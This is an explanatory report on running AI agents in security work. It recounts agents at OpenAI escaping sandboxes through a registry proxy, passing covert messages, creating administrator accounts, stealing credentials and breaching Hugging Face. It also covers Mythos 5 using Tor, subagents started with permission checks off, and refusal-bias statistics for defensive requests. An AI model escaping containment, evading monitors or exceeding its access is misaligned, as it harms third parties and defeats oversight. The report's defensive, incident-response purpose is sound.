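A defender's work can involve text identical to what an attacker would write, a difficulty that mostly doesn't arise in ordinary coding. Investigating a break-in requires reading the attacker's commands, taking apart malware and sometimes proving that a flaw is exploitable.

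Hugging Face met this problem in July while investigating the intrusion by OpenAI's models. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first sent the attack logs to leading commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the requests. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the commercial models as Claude Opus and Fable. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), and ran it on their own hardware, which also kept the credentials in the logs inside the company.

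Those blocks were mistakes by Anthropic's own standard, since its description of Fable 5's safeguards lists log analysis, incident response and malware reverse engineering among the benign uses that the classifiers are not meant to block. But Anthropic also sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says this "safety margin" was much larger than for any earlier model. It adds that a new classifier, trained after Amazon researchers found a way round the safeguards, flags harmless requests more often in routine coding and debugging.

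Anthropic does not appear to have published a false-alarm rate for the cyber classifiers. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic said its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but that figure includes justified blocks and covers subjects besides security. Most sessions have nothing to do with attacks, so the safeguards presumably trigger much more often for an incident responder.

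*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of refusals in defensive work, but the three models it tested date from 2024. It used 2,390 legitimate requests from a competition in which student teams defended live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. The rate was 43.8% for strengthening a system's settings, 34.3% for malware analysis, 18.9% for incident response and zero for log analysis. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused the most, at 19.5%. These percentages don't carry over to today's classifiers, because the models are old and the study counted only refusals by the models themselves.

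In the study, requests that mentioned authorisation, for instance by saying the user was on the defending team, were refused more often (21.8% against 11.6%). When the researchers removed those statements from the same requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. This result is worth checking on a current model. A company needs to tell its agent what it may do, so it should test the exact instructions on sample tasks before relying on them. Campbell and colleagues also warn that an agent can't always rephrase a refused request as a person would, and might leave a system exposed while reporting the job as done.

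Vetted access through the Cyber Verification Program reduces the blocks but also removes some protection. In a penetration test with loosened classifiers, auto mode may also provide little protection, for the reason suggested by the research model's 7%. The company would then depend mainly on its own network limits and a monitor that has the list of permitted targets.

The loosened safeguards should also reach as few people as possible. On a Team plan they apply to every user, so anyone who stole an employee's login would get them too. Enterprise and API customers can restrict them to one role or workspace. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access within two days, which is too long to wait during a break-in. The program also generally requires customers to let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse.

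Relaxing a safeguard can also disable its logging. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that an internal setting meant to stop one set of classifiers from blocking also stopped them from logging, so nobody could find the flagged traffic later without going back to the raw transcripts. A company that relaxes a check should send a harmless test request that would normally be blocked and confirm that it still appears in the log.

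### What an ordinary network alarm caught

In the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) case, the Tor traffic that exposed Mythos 5 set off a general security alarm, not one built for agents. The evaluation team began reading the agent's activity within minutes. AISI ended the runs within an hour of the alert and disabled internal access to its most capable models.

This kind of monitoring doesn't depend on knowing what an agent is trying to do. Because stolen data has to leave the machine, monitoring can also catch malware in a package, which auto mode can't. But the alarm came three days after the behaviour began. The agent had permission to use the internet, so its traffic to GitHub would have looked much like any developer's. If outbound connections had been blocked by default, the first attempt to use Tor could have raised an alert immediately.

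AISI is adding monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions as they happen. Keeping the network alarms as well would be sensible, since they depend on different evidence.

### What to log and who can stop the agent

A security checklist by hi120ki recommends recording every tool call, command and MCP server call with the time, so that investigators can reconstruct what the agent did. For security work, the record should probably include:

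- the task instructions, the model version and the permissions in force
- each action with its full parameters and result
- every network connection, including the blocked ones
- which credential the agent used, and on which system
- every denial or flag, and the name of anyone who overrode it
- any subagents (further agents that the first one starts), with a link to the original task

According to rud.is, an Anthropic employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start subagents with their permission checks switched off.

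The logs should go to a system that the agent's credentials can't change, because an intruder may try to erase the logs, as the attacker who compromised LiteLLM did with its workflow run records. The logs will also contain secrets and details of unfixed vulnerabilities, so only a few people should be able to read them.

At least one person on duty must be able to stop the agent without asking the engineer who started it. An engineer who starts a ten-hour job in the afternoon may be asleep before it ends. If nobody is on duty overnight, the monitor should be able to end the job by itself.

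Closing the agent's session may not be enough, because a subagent may still be running or a pull request may have started a workflow in the build pipeline. The person on duty therefore needs the authority to disconnect the machine, cancel pipeline jobs and revoke the agent's credentials, preferably in that order if malware might be present. Rehearsing these steps on a harmless job is worthwhile.

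## How hosting platforms and registries handle incidents

A company can stop its own agent in minutes, but it cannot search or repair servers run by GitHub, npm or a cloud provider. When attackers break into those servers, the company depends on the provider to find them and explain what they took.

### Who does what

Providers respond in roughly the same order. They detect the problem, contain it, revoke credentials, remove malicious material, notify the people affected, investigate, publish an account and change their rules. The steps overlap in practice, and the investigation can continue for weeks after the first notice. Maintainers of an affected project and customers who run agents have their own share of the work:

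| Step | Platform | Project's maintainers | Customer running an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Watches logins, releases and workflow runs | Look for releases they did not make | Watches the agent's network traffic and credentials |
| Contain | Suspends accounts, holds workflow runs | Disable the release workflow | Pauses agents and pipeline jobs |
| Revoke | Cancels the tokens it issued | Replace publishing credentials | Replaces every key the agent or its pipeline could reach |
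| Remove | Takes down malicious packages and repositories | Release a clean version | Deletes infected machines and stored copies of packages |
| Notify and publish | Tells account holders, then the public | Publish an advisory | Tells its own customers if it passed the problem on |
| Change the rules | Changes defaults for everyone | Tighten the release process | Narrows the agent's access |

Removal tends to be quick. npm took down the malicious axios releases in under three hours, and PyPI took about an hour to remove the package that Mythos 5 published. Neither registry can delete copies that customers have already installed or that sit in a company's own registry proxy.

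Revocation is harder because a provider can cancel only the credentials it issued. GitHub can cancel a stolen GitHub token, but if the thief has used it to copy an Amazon key from a build pipeline, the customer has to cancel that key.

### The breach of GitHub

GitHub went through this sequence for its own systems in May 2026. On 18 May it found that an attacker had compromised an employee's computer through a malicious extension for the VS Code editor. According to GitHub's *Investigation update* (2026), staff removed the extension, isolated the computer and replaced critical credentials that day and the next, starting with those an attacker could use to do the most damage. GitHub published its first account on 20 May. The attacker claimed to have taken about 3,800 internal repositories, and GitHub said this was broadly consistent with its findings.

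GitHub did not name the extension. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026) identifies it as an altered version of Nx Console, the extension that had automatically installed malicious Nx packages on some computers the year before.

GitHub found no evidence that the attacker had reached customers' repositories, but some of its internal repositories contained customer information, such as excerpts from support conversations. GitHub promised to contact anyone affected.

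On 26 May GitHub also replaced the key that signs updates for GitHub Enterprise Server, the version that companies run on their own machines. GitHub said all existing downloads were genuine and the change was a precaution. Customers had to add the new public key to their servers, because a server without it will reject every later update, including security fixes. A company that uses an agent to maintain such a server should tell the agent to stop if a signature check fails, because the agent might otherwise try to skip the check to finish the update.

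The cloud hosting company Railway attributes $740,000 in fraudulent AI charges to a recent breach, according to a report linked in TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack*.

### OpenAI's models at Hugging Face

The year's best-documented incident began at OpenAI in July 2026, while the company was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a highly capable internal research model on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit vulnerabilities. The models ran without their usual cyber safeguards, in sandboxes with no direct internet access. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models could install packages only through an internal registry proxy, JFrog's Artifactory, which OpenAI ran on its own servers. A company might well choose the same arrangement for its own agents.

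OpenAI's later technical report traces the trouble to May, when an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach and left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own. OpenAI had given them shared credentials for the proxy, so they could do this without breaking in. By 26 May some had also found a flaw that let them reach the internet through the proxy. An internal team noticed some of this activity around that time.

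On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged an agent probing the internal network. On-call staff linked the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using Artifactory to pass messages, but advised that the test did not have to stop.

The agents' activity overloaded Artifactory late on 4 July. While restoring it, responders found an administrator account that nobody had authorised. They took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the system and reported the flaw to JFrog. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents regained internet access by another route through the proxy, using a flaw unknown at the time. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the message board.

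The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. On 10 July, one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the others. Over the next three days, agents used credentials like these and flaws in how Hugging Face processed datasets to run code on 41 of its production workers. They went from running code on one worker to controlling parts of several server clusters in under 13 hours. They also took credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and staff messaging system, and downloaded four private code repositories.

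One agent changed a private repository and opened a draft pull request, which started a workflow in Hugging Face's build pipeline. Nobody merged the change. Hugging Face says it checked its published packages and container images and found them clean, so the intrusion does not seem to have compromised its users' supply chain.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its monitoring uses a language model to sort security alerts, and a combination of alerts revealed the attack. Staff fixed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines, revoked the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. They also brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. On 16 July, five days after the agents first got in, the company published an account and advised its users to replace their access tokens. Much of the intrusion had taken place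 over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes on any day.

On 17 July, when neither company knew who was responsible, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity in its own research systems led OpenAI to investigate ExploitGym again. The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them during its own response, and had come across OpenAI's server name in its investigation (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

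In the early hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages. OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym from running, cut the test environment's outbound access and eventually removed Artifactory from that environment. On 25 July it stopped all use of the research model.

Deleting accounts would not have been enough, because anyone who copies a signing key can keep making new credentials until the owner replaces the key. In a separate episode on 19 July, agents running a different internal model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's cache and used it to create a new administrator credential. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), from the news site Axios (unrelated to the JavaScript library), also describes this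 episode.

By 28 July OpenAI had identified four accounts, on four services other than Hugging Face, that its models had accessed with publicly exposed credentials. The models used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the remaining two. OpenAI said it was notifying the services directly.

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning and says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but staff had already received an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and decided to let the test continue. OpenAI's new rule for pausing may therefore matter more than the new monitor. It expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. The company is also deciding in advance who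 has the authority to stop a test, isolate systems and approve a restart. A company running a few agents could adopt the same pausing rule at almost no cost.

The two companies' accounts also differ on the scale of the incident. Hugging Face's first notice mentioned "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials, whereas OpenAI's technical report lists production databases, dozens of outside services' keys and source code. Hugging Face had said its assessment was unfinished, so the difference is no sign of bad faith. But a customer deciding which keys to replace should treat the exposure described in a first notice as the minimum.

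### Three campaigns on GitHub in autumn 2026

From September to November 2026, attackers used stolen GitHub credentials to run at least three large campaigns. In each, they planted code in repositories that the stolen accounts could change, usually in an automated workflow, to collect the secrets available to the build pipeline. Reports on these campaigns are easy to confuse because the methods are similar and some accounts appear in more than one campaign.

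| Campaign | Active in 2026 | Accounts | Repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GhostAction | From 31 August, with a much larger wave from 7 October | More than 500 in the October wave | Tens of thousands in the October wave |
| Gheist | From mid-September | More than 850 | More than 13,500 planted branches; no repository total |
| wfx-loot, also called WFX Phantom | From 10 November | 4,837 | Tests in 61,764; theft in at least 1,806 |

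*Credential-Stealing GitHub Actions Workflows Planted in Tens of Thousands of Repositories* (The Hacker News, 2026) traces GhostAction, the oldest campaign, to September 2025, when it took 3,325 secrets from 817 repositories. In the October 2026 wave, the attacker used one maintainer's account to add the malicious workflow, disguised as a security audit, to 318 repositories in 16 minutes. *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos* (Poireault, 2026) also describes the October wave, but it appeared on 9 November, just before wfx-loot began, and could easily be mistaken for a report of that later campaign.

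The Gheist campaign overlapped with GhostAction in time, but *Gheist* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) treats them as distinct because they used different workflow files and different ways of extracting secrets. Gheist's workflows printed secrets into GitHub's own logs, which the attacker downloaded through GitHub, so blocking unfamiliar addresses would not have helped. *Two GitHub Campaigns, One Weak Point* (Smith, 2026) names another campaign from October, Testmetest, which also relied on stolen developer credentials.

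The security company Aikido reported 4,837 hijacked accounts in the wfx-loot attack. StepSecurity's *WFX Phantom* appears to describe the same attack under another name. The Hacker News' *Attacker Used 4,837 Hijacked GitHub Accounts to Run a CI Secret Stealer* (2026) reports that the attacker first opened a harmless pull request in each of 61,764 repositories to test whether the stolen account could write there. The attacker then added malicious code to some of them, and it ran in at least 1,806, or about 3% of those tested. TechRadar gives 1,835, presumably from a later count. SafeDep, another security company, found malicious commits in 8,093 repositories, including some where the code never ran. All of these figures cover only public repositories, so the true totals are probably higher.

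A stolen account can also endanger other people's projects. Of the test pull requests, 10,431 went to repositories that the compromised account did not own but could reach as a collaborator or member of an organisation. Giving an agent a token that works for only one repository would limit this spread.

*Check your GitHub repos* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the wfx-loot code collected keys for AI tools as well as cloud credentials. The code also changed settings in victims' Amazon and Microsoft cloud accounts so the attacker could get back in after victims replaced every key. The attacker usually reverted the malicious change within minutes and deleted the record of the workflow run. Often the only remaining sign was a missing number in the repository's sequence of runs.

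#### What GitHub did

GitHub had introduced its main defence before these campaigns. Since 28 July, it has automatically held potentially malicious workflow runs until a collaborator approves them on its website (GitHub, 2026). The collaborator must be logged in through a browser, so a stolen token alone is not enough.

The hold worked well against Gheist in public repositories, where McCarthy and Ramati found that every run they checked was still waiting for approval. But the hold does not cover private repositories, where companies keep most of their own code, and Gheist's workflows did run there. Zorz notes in *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (2026) that the secrets at risk often include production credentials.

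GhostAction and wfx-loot also ran in public repositories after the hold took effect, so GitHub's detection must have missed some of their workflows. In about 90% of the repositories SafeDep counted, the wfx-loot attacker added code to an existing workflow, which may be harder to recognise than a new file.

A company can add a stricter rule itself. In June GitHub released a preview of a setting that lets administrators list who may start workflows and which events may trigger them. If the company runs its tests separately, administrators could use this setting to keep an agent that only drafts fixes from starting any workflow that holds a secret.

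GitHub does not appear to have published its own account of the wfx-loot campaign. Wiz reported Gheist to GitHub, and by 24 October about two-thirds of the compromised accounts had disappeared from the platform. McCarthy and Ramati interpret this as a likely sign that GitHub responded. Customers therefore can't assume that the platform will notify them, and should also follow outside security companies.

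Many of the victims could have acted earlier. Wiz traced some of Gheist's credentials to previous supply-chain attacks, including the Trivy compromise in March, and 57 of its accounts had already been hit in another GitHub campaign in May. Accounts hit by GhostAction in October were also more likely to be hit by wfx-loot in November, though Aikido thinks the attackers were different. This is probably because stolen credentials circulate among criminals and keep working until their owners cancel them.

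### What npm changed after Shai-Hulud

The Shai-Hulud worm of September 2025 spread because a stolen npm token was enough to publish a package. In response, GitHub cancelled all of npm's "classic" tokens, which never expired, in December 2025 and limited newer tokens with publishing rights to a lifetime of 90 days.

Attackers got past these changes within months. In February 2026 someone published an unauthorised Cline release using a token that the company had failed to cancel, and in March an attacker stole the axios maintainer's credentials from the maintainer's computer. A token that expires in a few months still works for an attacker who publishes within days. The SAP and TanStack attacks in April and May took over the projects' own release workflows, so tighter rules for stored tokens would not have stopped them.

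Staged publishing, which GitHub introduced in May, protects better against both kinds of attack because a person still has to approve the release. There seems to be no public case of an attacker defeating it, but that is weak evidence because the feature is new and projects have to opt in.

Other changes take effect without anyone opting in. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) points out that many of GitHub's measures from March to July 2026 changed defaults instead of adding options. For example, since June the newest version of GitHub's standard tool for fetching code has blocked the usual forms of a common mistake, in which a workflow with access to secrets runs code from a stranger's pull request. GitHub scheduled the same change for older supported versions in July. Defaults matter here because the Nx attack began in a project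 that still had an old, overly permissive one.

### When the intruder reaches the model's supplier

A company that runs Claude agents also depends on Anthropic and, indirectly, on the software Anthropic buys. In October 2026, researchers at the security startup Cathedral said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) reports both sides. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations with Claude. The company said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

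According to Anthropic, customers' code and prompts were not exposed, so the incident gives little reason to stop using its agents. The contact details could still help an attacker write a convincing fake notice. Staff who receive an urgent message that appears to come from Anthropic or another supplier should open the supplier's website themselves and check for the notice there before following any instructions.

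### How long people waited for a warning

The dates in the public accounts make a rough comparison possible. All of them are from 2026.

| Case | Access began | Someone responsible noticed | Affected people or the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's internal repositories | Not published | 18 May | 20 May |
| Hugging Face, warning its users | 11 July | Week of 13 July | 16 July |
| OpenAI, warning Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 July | 20 July |
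| Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's tests | January | August | 9 September |
| wfx-loot | 10 November | GitHub has given no date | By 12 November, from security companies |

The date for OpenAI favors the company because it is counted from the alert that led to the discovery. Counting from the 27 June alert, OpenAI took 23 days to warn Hugging Face, although there was no breach of Hugging Face to report for the first two weeks.

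In the GitHub, Hugging Face and OpenAI cases, the warning came within days of the discovery. Much of the delay in the OpenAI and Opus 4.6 cases came before anyone had noticed. Requiring suppliers to give notice within, say, 72 hours of discovery would therefore do little about the most dangerous period. Short-lived keys help more. If an intruder had copied a customer's key on 11 July, a 15-minute key would have expired before Hugging Face's notice on 16 July. A key with 45 days left would have worked for 40 days after the notice, unless the customer cancelled it.

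### After a notice arrives

Early notices leave out a lot, so the company has to act before it knows whether it is affected. For an agent that fixes dependencies, this order makes sense:

1. Pause every agent that uses the platform, along with its subagents and scheduled jobs. Stop the pipeline workflows they can start, and block package updates. An agent that keeps working might install the malicious release again or publish something with a stolen key.

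2. Disconnect any machine that may be infected, and save its logs and a copy of its disk. This has to come before revocation because some malware deletes data when a stolen token stops working. It should take minutes, and nobody should start analysing the copy yet.

3. Revoke credentials before investigating. The list should cover everything the agent and its pipeline could reach, including SSH keys, login sessions and the permissions of connected apps. Replacing a key that nobody stole costs a little work, while waiting gives a thief more time to use it.

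4. Rebuild the machines from a known clean image instead of trying to remove the malware. Clear package caches and the internal registry proxy too, or the new machine may download the same bad version.

5. Inspect the agent's settings files before anyone opens a project. Look for unfamiliar startup commands, MCP servers, plugins and saved permissions on every branch. Mini Shai-Hulud used files like these to restart itself on clean machines.

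6. Review what the agent published while the platform was compromised. This includes packages, merged pull requests, changes to workflows and comments that other agents may read. If a bad release went out, withdraw it and warn the people who installed it.

For step 3, someone should try each old key and confirm that it fails. LiteLLM and Cline each meant to revoke a key but left it working. After an attack like wfx-loot, staff also need to check who is allowed to sign in to each cloud account, because the attacker may have added a way in that works without a stolen key.

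The investigation can start once the keys no longer work. Logs of workflow runs may be incomplete, so it helps to compare them with the cloud provider's records, which an attacker with only a GitHub token can't delete. In the Gheist case, those records showed workflows signing in to cloud accounts from the attacker's branches, even where the attacker had deleted the runs from GitHub.

Agents can speed up this work. At Hugging Face, they analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. They should run in a new environment with read-only copies of the logs, because the paused agents' machines and settings also need checking. The company also needs to know beforehand that its model will do the work. Anthropic's models refused a large part of Hugging Face's investigation (Fortune, 2026), so Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own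 hardware before an incident. A company without suitable hardware could instead apply for vetted access in advance and test the model on old attack logs.

Agents can return to work one task at a time, starting with tasks that need no credentials. Before restoring publishing rights, a person should confirm that the platform has closed the route the attacker used. OpenAI fixed the flaw it knew about and restarted its tests two days after taking the compromised proxy offline, but its agents found another flaw within hours.

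## Deciding which security tasks to give the agent

Even with good controls in place, a company has to decide which jobs are worth the risk that remains. Take an invented company that sells payroll software to small businesses. It has 80 engineers and four security staff, keeps its code in 60 GitHub repositories, runs its service in one cloud account and publishes an npm package that customers install. It is considering three jobs for a Claude agent:

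- Reading: the agent reads code and security alerts and writes reports, but can't change anything.
- Fixing: the agent proposes changes, and an engineer decides whether to merge them.
- Responding: during an attack, the agent acts alone and can change credentials and deploy software.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises companies to decide how much autonomy an agent needs before choosing technical controls. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) describes the NCSC's three levels, in which the agent only suggests, acts with a person's approval, or acts alone. The payroll company's jobs roughly match these levels, although an engineer who merges a fix approves the result, not each step.

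### Reading code and alerts

A hijacked read-only agent couldn't alter the payroll service, but it could leak the code it reads, any passwords in that code and the list of unfixed flaws. It could also mislead the staff. If an attacker planted text in a log that persuaded the agent to dismiss an alert, the security team might never look at that alert.

Giving the agent a read-only token for the repositories under review and a sandbox that can connect only to the model provider would prevent most leaks, but the provider would still receive the code. Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* lists data retention and legal jurisdiction among the points the NCSC wants companies to check.

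Before approving the job, the company can run the agent on old alerts whose outcomes it already knows. Suppose it uses 200 alerts, 20 of which were real attacks, and the agent recognises all 20. That is encouraging, but an agent that misses 14% of attacks would still catch all 20 about 5% of the time, so staff should keep checking a sample of the alerts the agent dismisses, and every dismissed alert that concerns live payroll data.

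The company should stop the agent if it tries to reach an unlisted address and nobody can explain why. If the agent turns out to have dismissed a real attack, people should go back to reading every alert until they know why it did. With those conditions, this job is fairly easy to approve.

### Proposing fixes that a person merges

A compromised fixing agent could write to one repository, and a malicious package that ran in its tests might be able to do the same. If an engineer merged a bad change, it could expose every customer's payroll data or, through the npm package, infect customers' computers.

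The safety of this job depends on the engineer as much as on the agent. In the AISI incident, a maintainer refused malicious code from Mythos 5, but the maintainer didn't know the contributor. Engineers may well be less suspicious of a pull request from their own company's agent.

To limit the damage, the agent should have no release credentials and should not be able to start a workflow that has them. A person should also approve each release separately from the merge.

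The company could begin by running a few hundred jobs on one repository that customers don't depend on. It should record how many of the agent's changes engineers merge, how many they later reverse and how often the agent edits files outside its task. It should also test the engineers by occasionally putting a harmless mistake into one of the agent's pull requests, with someone ready to withdraw it. If the engineers miss half of these mistakes, human review provides much less protection than the company assumes.

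The company should suspend the agent if it merges its own change or disables a test to make a fix pass. A growing queue of unreviewed changes is also a reason to pause the agent, because rushed engineers will start approving changes out of habit.

### How many flaws agents have helped to fix

The largest published results come from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic (2026) announced in April with Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and others. The partners use a Mythos model to look for flaws in important software, and Anthropic has also used it to scan open-source projects. According to the extract from Anthropic's update in skybrian-links' *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had found an estimated 23,019 flaws in open-source software by late May, including 6,202 of high or critical severity.

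Repairs have been much slower. Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in June that maintainers had fixed 97 of the 1,596 flaws reported to them, or about 6%. The project was only two months old, which explains some of the gap. Anthropic later claimed 421 fixes, but after five months VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, could not make the entries in Anthropic's public records add up to that number. The main list had 82 entries for one type of public identifier and 77 for another, while a separate list had 70 and 49. Not every fix gets an identifier, so 421 could still be right, but outsiders can't confirm it from these records.

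In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier objects that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic withheld the details. Some secrecy is normal, though, and Anthropic cites the industry convention of keeping a flaw private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch appears, so that people can update before attackers learn of it.

The number of flaws fixed is also a poor measure of how many attacks the fixes prevent. For 2025, Digital Watch reports more than 40,000 flaws with public identifiers and about 400 newly exploited ones in CISA's catalogue. At that ratio, fixing 100 typical flaws would remove about one that attackers use. The NCSC recommends starting with the systems that outsiders can reach, which should prevent more attacks per fix.

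Anthropic considers the bottleneck to be people's capacity to sort, report and patch flaws. At the payroll company, a reading agent could easily produce more findings than four security staff have time to check. A fixing agent would do more to relieve the bottleneck, as long as engineers can keep up with its changes. The company could judge the benefit by comparing the number of days between an alert and a fix on the live service before and after it deploys the agent.

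### What a small risk becomes over a year

If the company starts 40 agent runs each working day, it will have about 10,000 in a year. When every run has the same independent chance *p* of an incident, the chance of at least one in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Two published counts from the summer's incidents give very different results:

| Published count | 10 runs | 100 runs | 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
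| 6 affected runs in 141,006 (Anthropic's first review) | 0.04% | 0.4% | 35% |
| 10 affected runs in 122 (AISI) | 57% | Over 99.9% | Practically certain |

Neither rate applies to the payroll company, because AISI's test conditions were unusual and many of Anthropic's runs may never have come across an open connection. The two organisations also tested different models and counted slightly different things.

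Even so, the rates differ by a factor of about 1,900, which suggests that conditions matter a great deal. Halving the number of runs would only roughly halve a small risk, while closing the network or giving the agent a permitted way to stop might reduce it far more.

The runs weren't independent either, because four of Anthropic's six affected runs were attempts at the same badly configured test. Counting three incidents instead of six runs lowers the 35% to 19%. In a company, one wrong network setting could similarly affect every job until someone corrected it.

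A successful trial can't rule out rare failures. If the true rate were one serious incident in 1,000 runs, a trial of 300 runs would show none about 74% of the time. At that rate, the company could expect about ten incidents in its first full year. It should therefore approve a job only if it could cope with the worst thing the agent could do with its permissions.

### Choosing between a public model and Mythos

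For the payroll company, the choice between a public model and vetted access to Mythos depends mainly on which tasks each allows:

| | Public model, such as Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 with vetted access |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing source code and patching known flaws | Yes | Yes |
| Analysing logs and malware during an attack | Permitted, but classifiers blocked it at Hugging Face in July | Yes, under Defense Access |
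| Writing exploits for an authorised penetration test | Blocked | Yes, under Red Team Access |
| Who can use it | Any customer | Applicants whom Anthropic approves |
| Special conditions | None of the isolation practices that Anthropic asks of testers | Vetting and, generally, data retention |

Access to Mythos was once much narrower. According to Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, the project started with 50 partners and then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. The expansion focused on sectors such as power, water and healthcare, so a payroll company would probably not have been a priority.

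Anthropic does not yet seem to have published the practices it promised for Mythos partners, so its practices for testers remain the best guide to what it considers careful.

The payroll company should start with a public model for reading and fixing code. Schneier disputes that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. If he is right, vetted access would add little to ordinary code review. The company can check this by comparing a public model's findings with those of Claude Security, which uses Mythos.

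Incident investigation is a better reason to apply, at least for the few people who do it, because a block during an attack could delay them by hours.

### What official guidance asks for

The most detailed official advice is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with CISA, the US National Security Agency and the cyber agencies of the UK, Canada and New Zealand. CISA (2026) released it on 1 May. It refers companies to general frameworks from NIST, the US standards body, for managing AI risk, developing software securely and verifying every access request.

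These are recommendations, and a private company has no general legal duty to follow them. The law firm Crowell & Moring nevertheless expects compliance demands to grow, and its *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) advises companies to keep records of how they reduced the risk. The payroll company's trial results would be useful in those records.

At their strictest, the agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would exclude even the reading job, since source code and security alerts are sensitive. The agencies probably don't mean it that strictly for security work. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) wrote that agents could become a "powerful force multiplier for cyber defenders" and encouraged companies to start with lower-risk uses. The NCSC has also published advice on using AI to find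 vulnerabilities.

The fixing job fits the rest of the joint guidance well. The agencies want a person to approve high-impact actions, and they want the operator, not the agent, to decide which actions count as high-impact. They would also bar agents from changing their own privileges, and they recommend expanding autonomy in stages and withdrawing it after failures.

Their suggestion to let several agents jointly approve actions with moderate stakes seems weaker. The same planted text could mislead all the agents that use the same model, so their agreement may add little protection.

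The NCSC added interim advice on 20 August, after the summer's incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC advises companies not to rely solely on safeguards built into a model. The NCSC also advises them to make named people responsible for each agent's operation and to be able to halt the agent immediately, if necessary by cutting its connection to the model. Formal guidance is due to replace this advice.

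None of these documents sets an acceptable failure rate. The joint guidance recommends sorting actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but leaves each company to set the thresholds. The agencies also admit that gaps in current tests can make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". This makes it difficult to apply their advice to expand autonomy as confidence grows, because a company may not know how much confidence its tests justify.

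### Acting alone during an attack

A responding agent with the powers the payroll company is considering could, if compromised, replace every credential, lock out the staff and send malicious software to all customers. It would also be unusually exposed to planted instructions, because the attacker writes part of what it reads, such as the file names and web requests in logs.

In a hypothetical example from the joint guidance, an insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs at the same time. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. During a real attack, cleaning up the logs would destroy evidence that investigators need.

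#### The case for refusing

Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, argued in September that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers do. Martin (2026) summarises his reasoning in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacker's tool gets a clear signal when it succeeds, while a defender often can't tell whether an action worked. A failed attack may do the attacker little harm, but a bad defensive action affects the live systems the defender wants to protect. Chismon gives the example of a patch that takes down the company's remote-access network, and considers safe autonomous defence an unsolved problem.

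False alarms make this worse. Suppose the payroll company gets 2,000 alerts a year, of which 10 are real attacks. If the agent responds correctly to every attack but also acts on 1% of the false alarms, it will intervene about 30 times, and about 20 of those will be mistakes. If each mistake stopped the payroll service for an hour, the agent might do more damage than some of the attacks.

Anthropic was also cautious about this kind of power in its own systems. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) says the company made extensive autonomous use of Mythos Preview in April but did not give the model permission to manage access controls.

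#### The case against refusing

Attackers also use agents, and they don't have to wait for approval. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the most dangerous users now stand out for how they orchestrate their attacks rather than for their technical skill.

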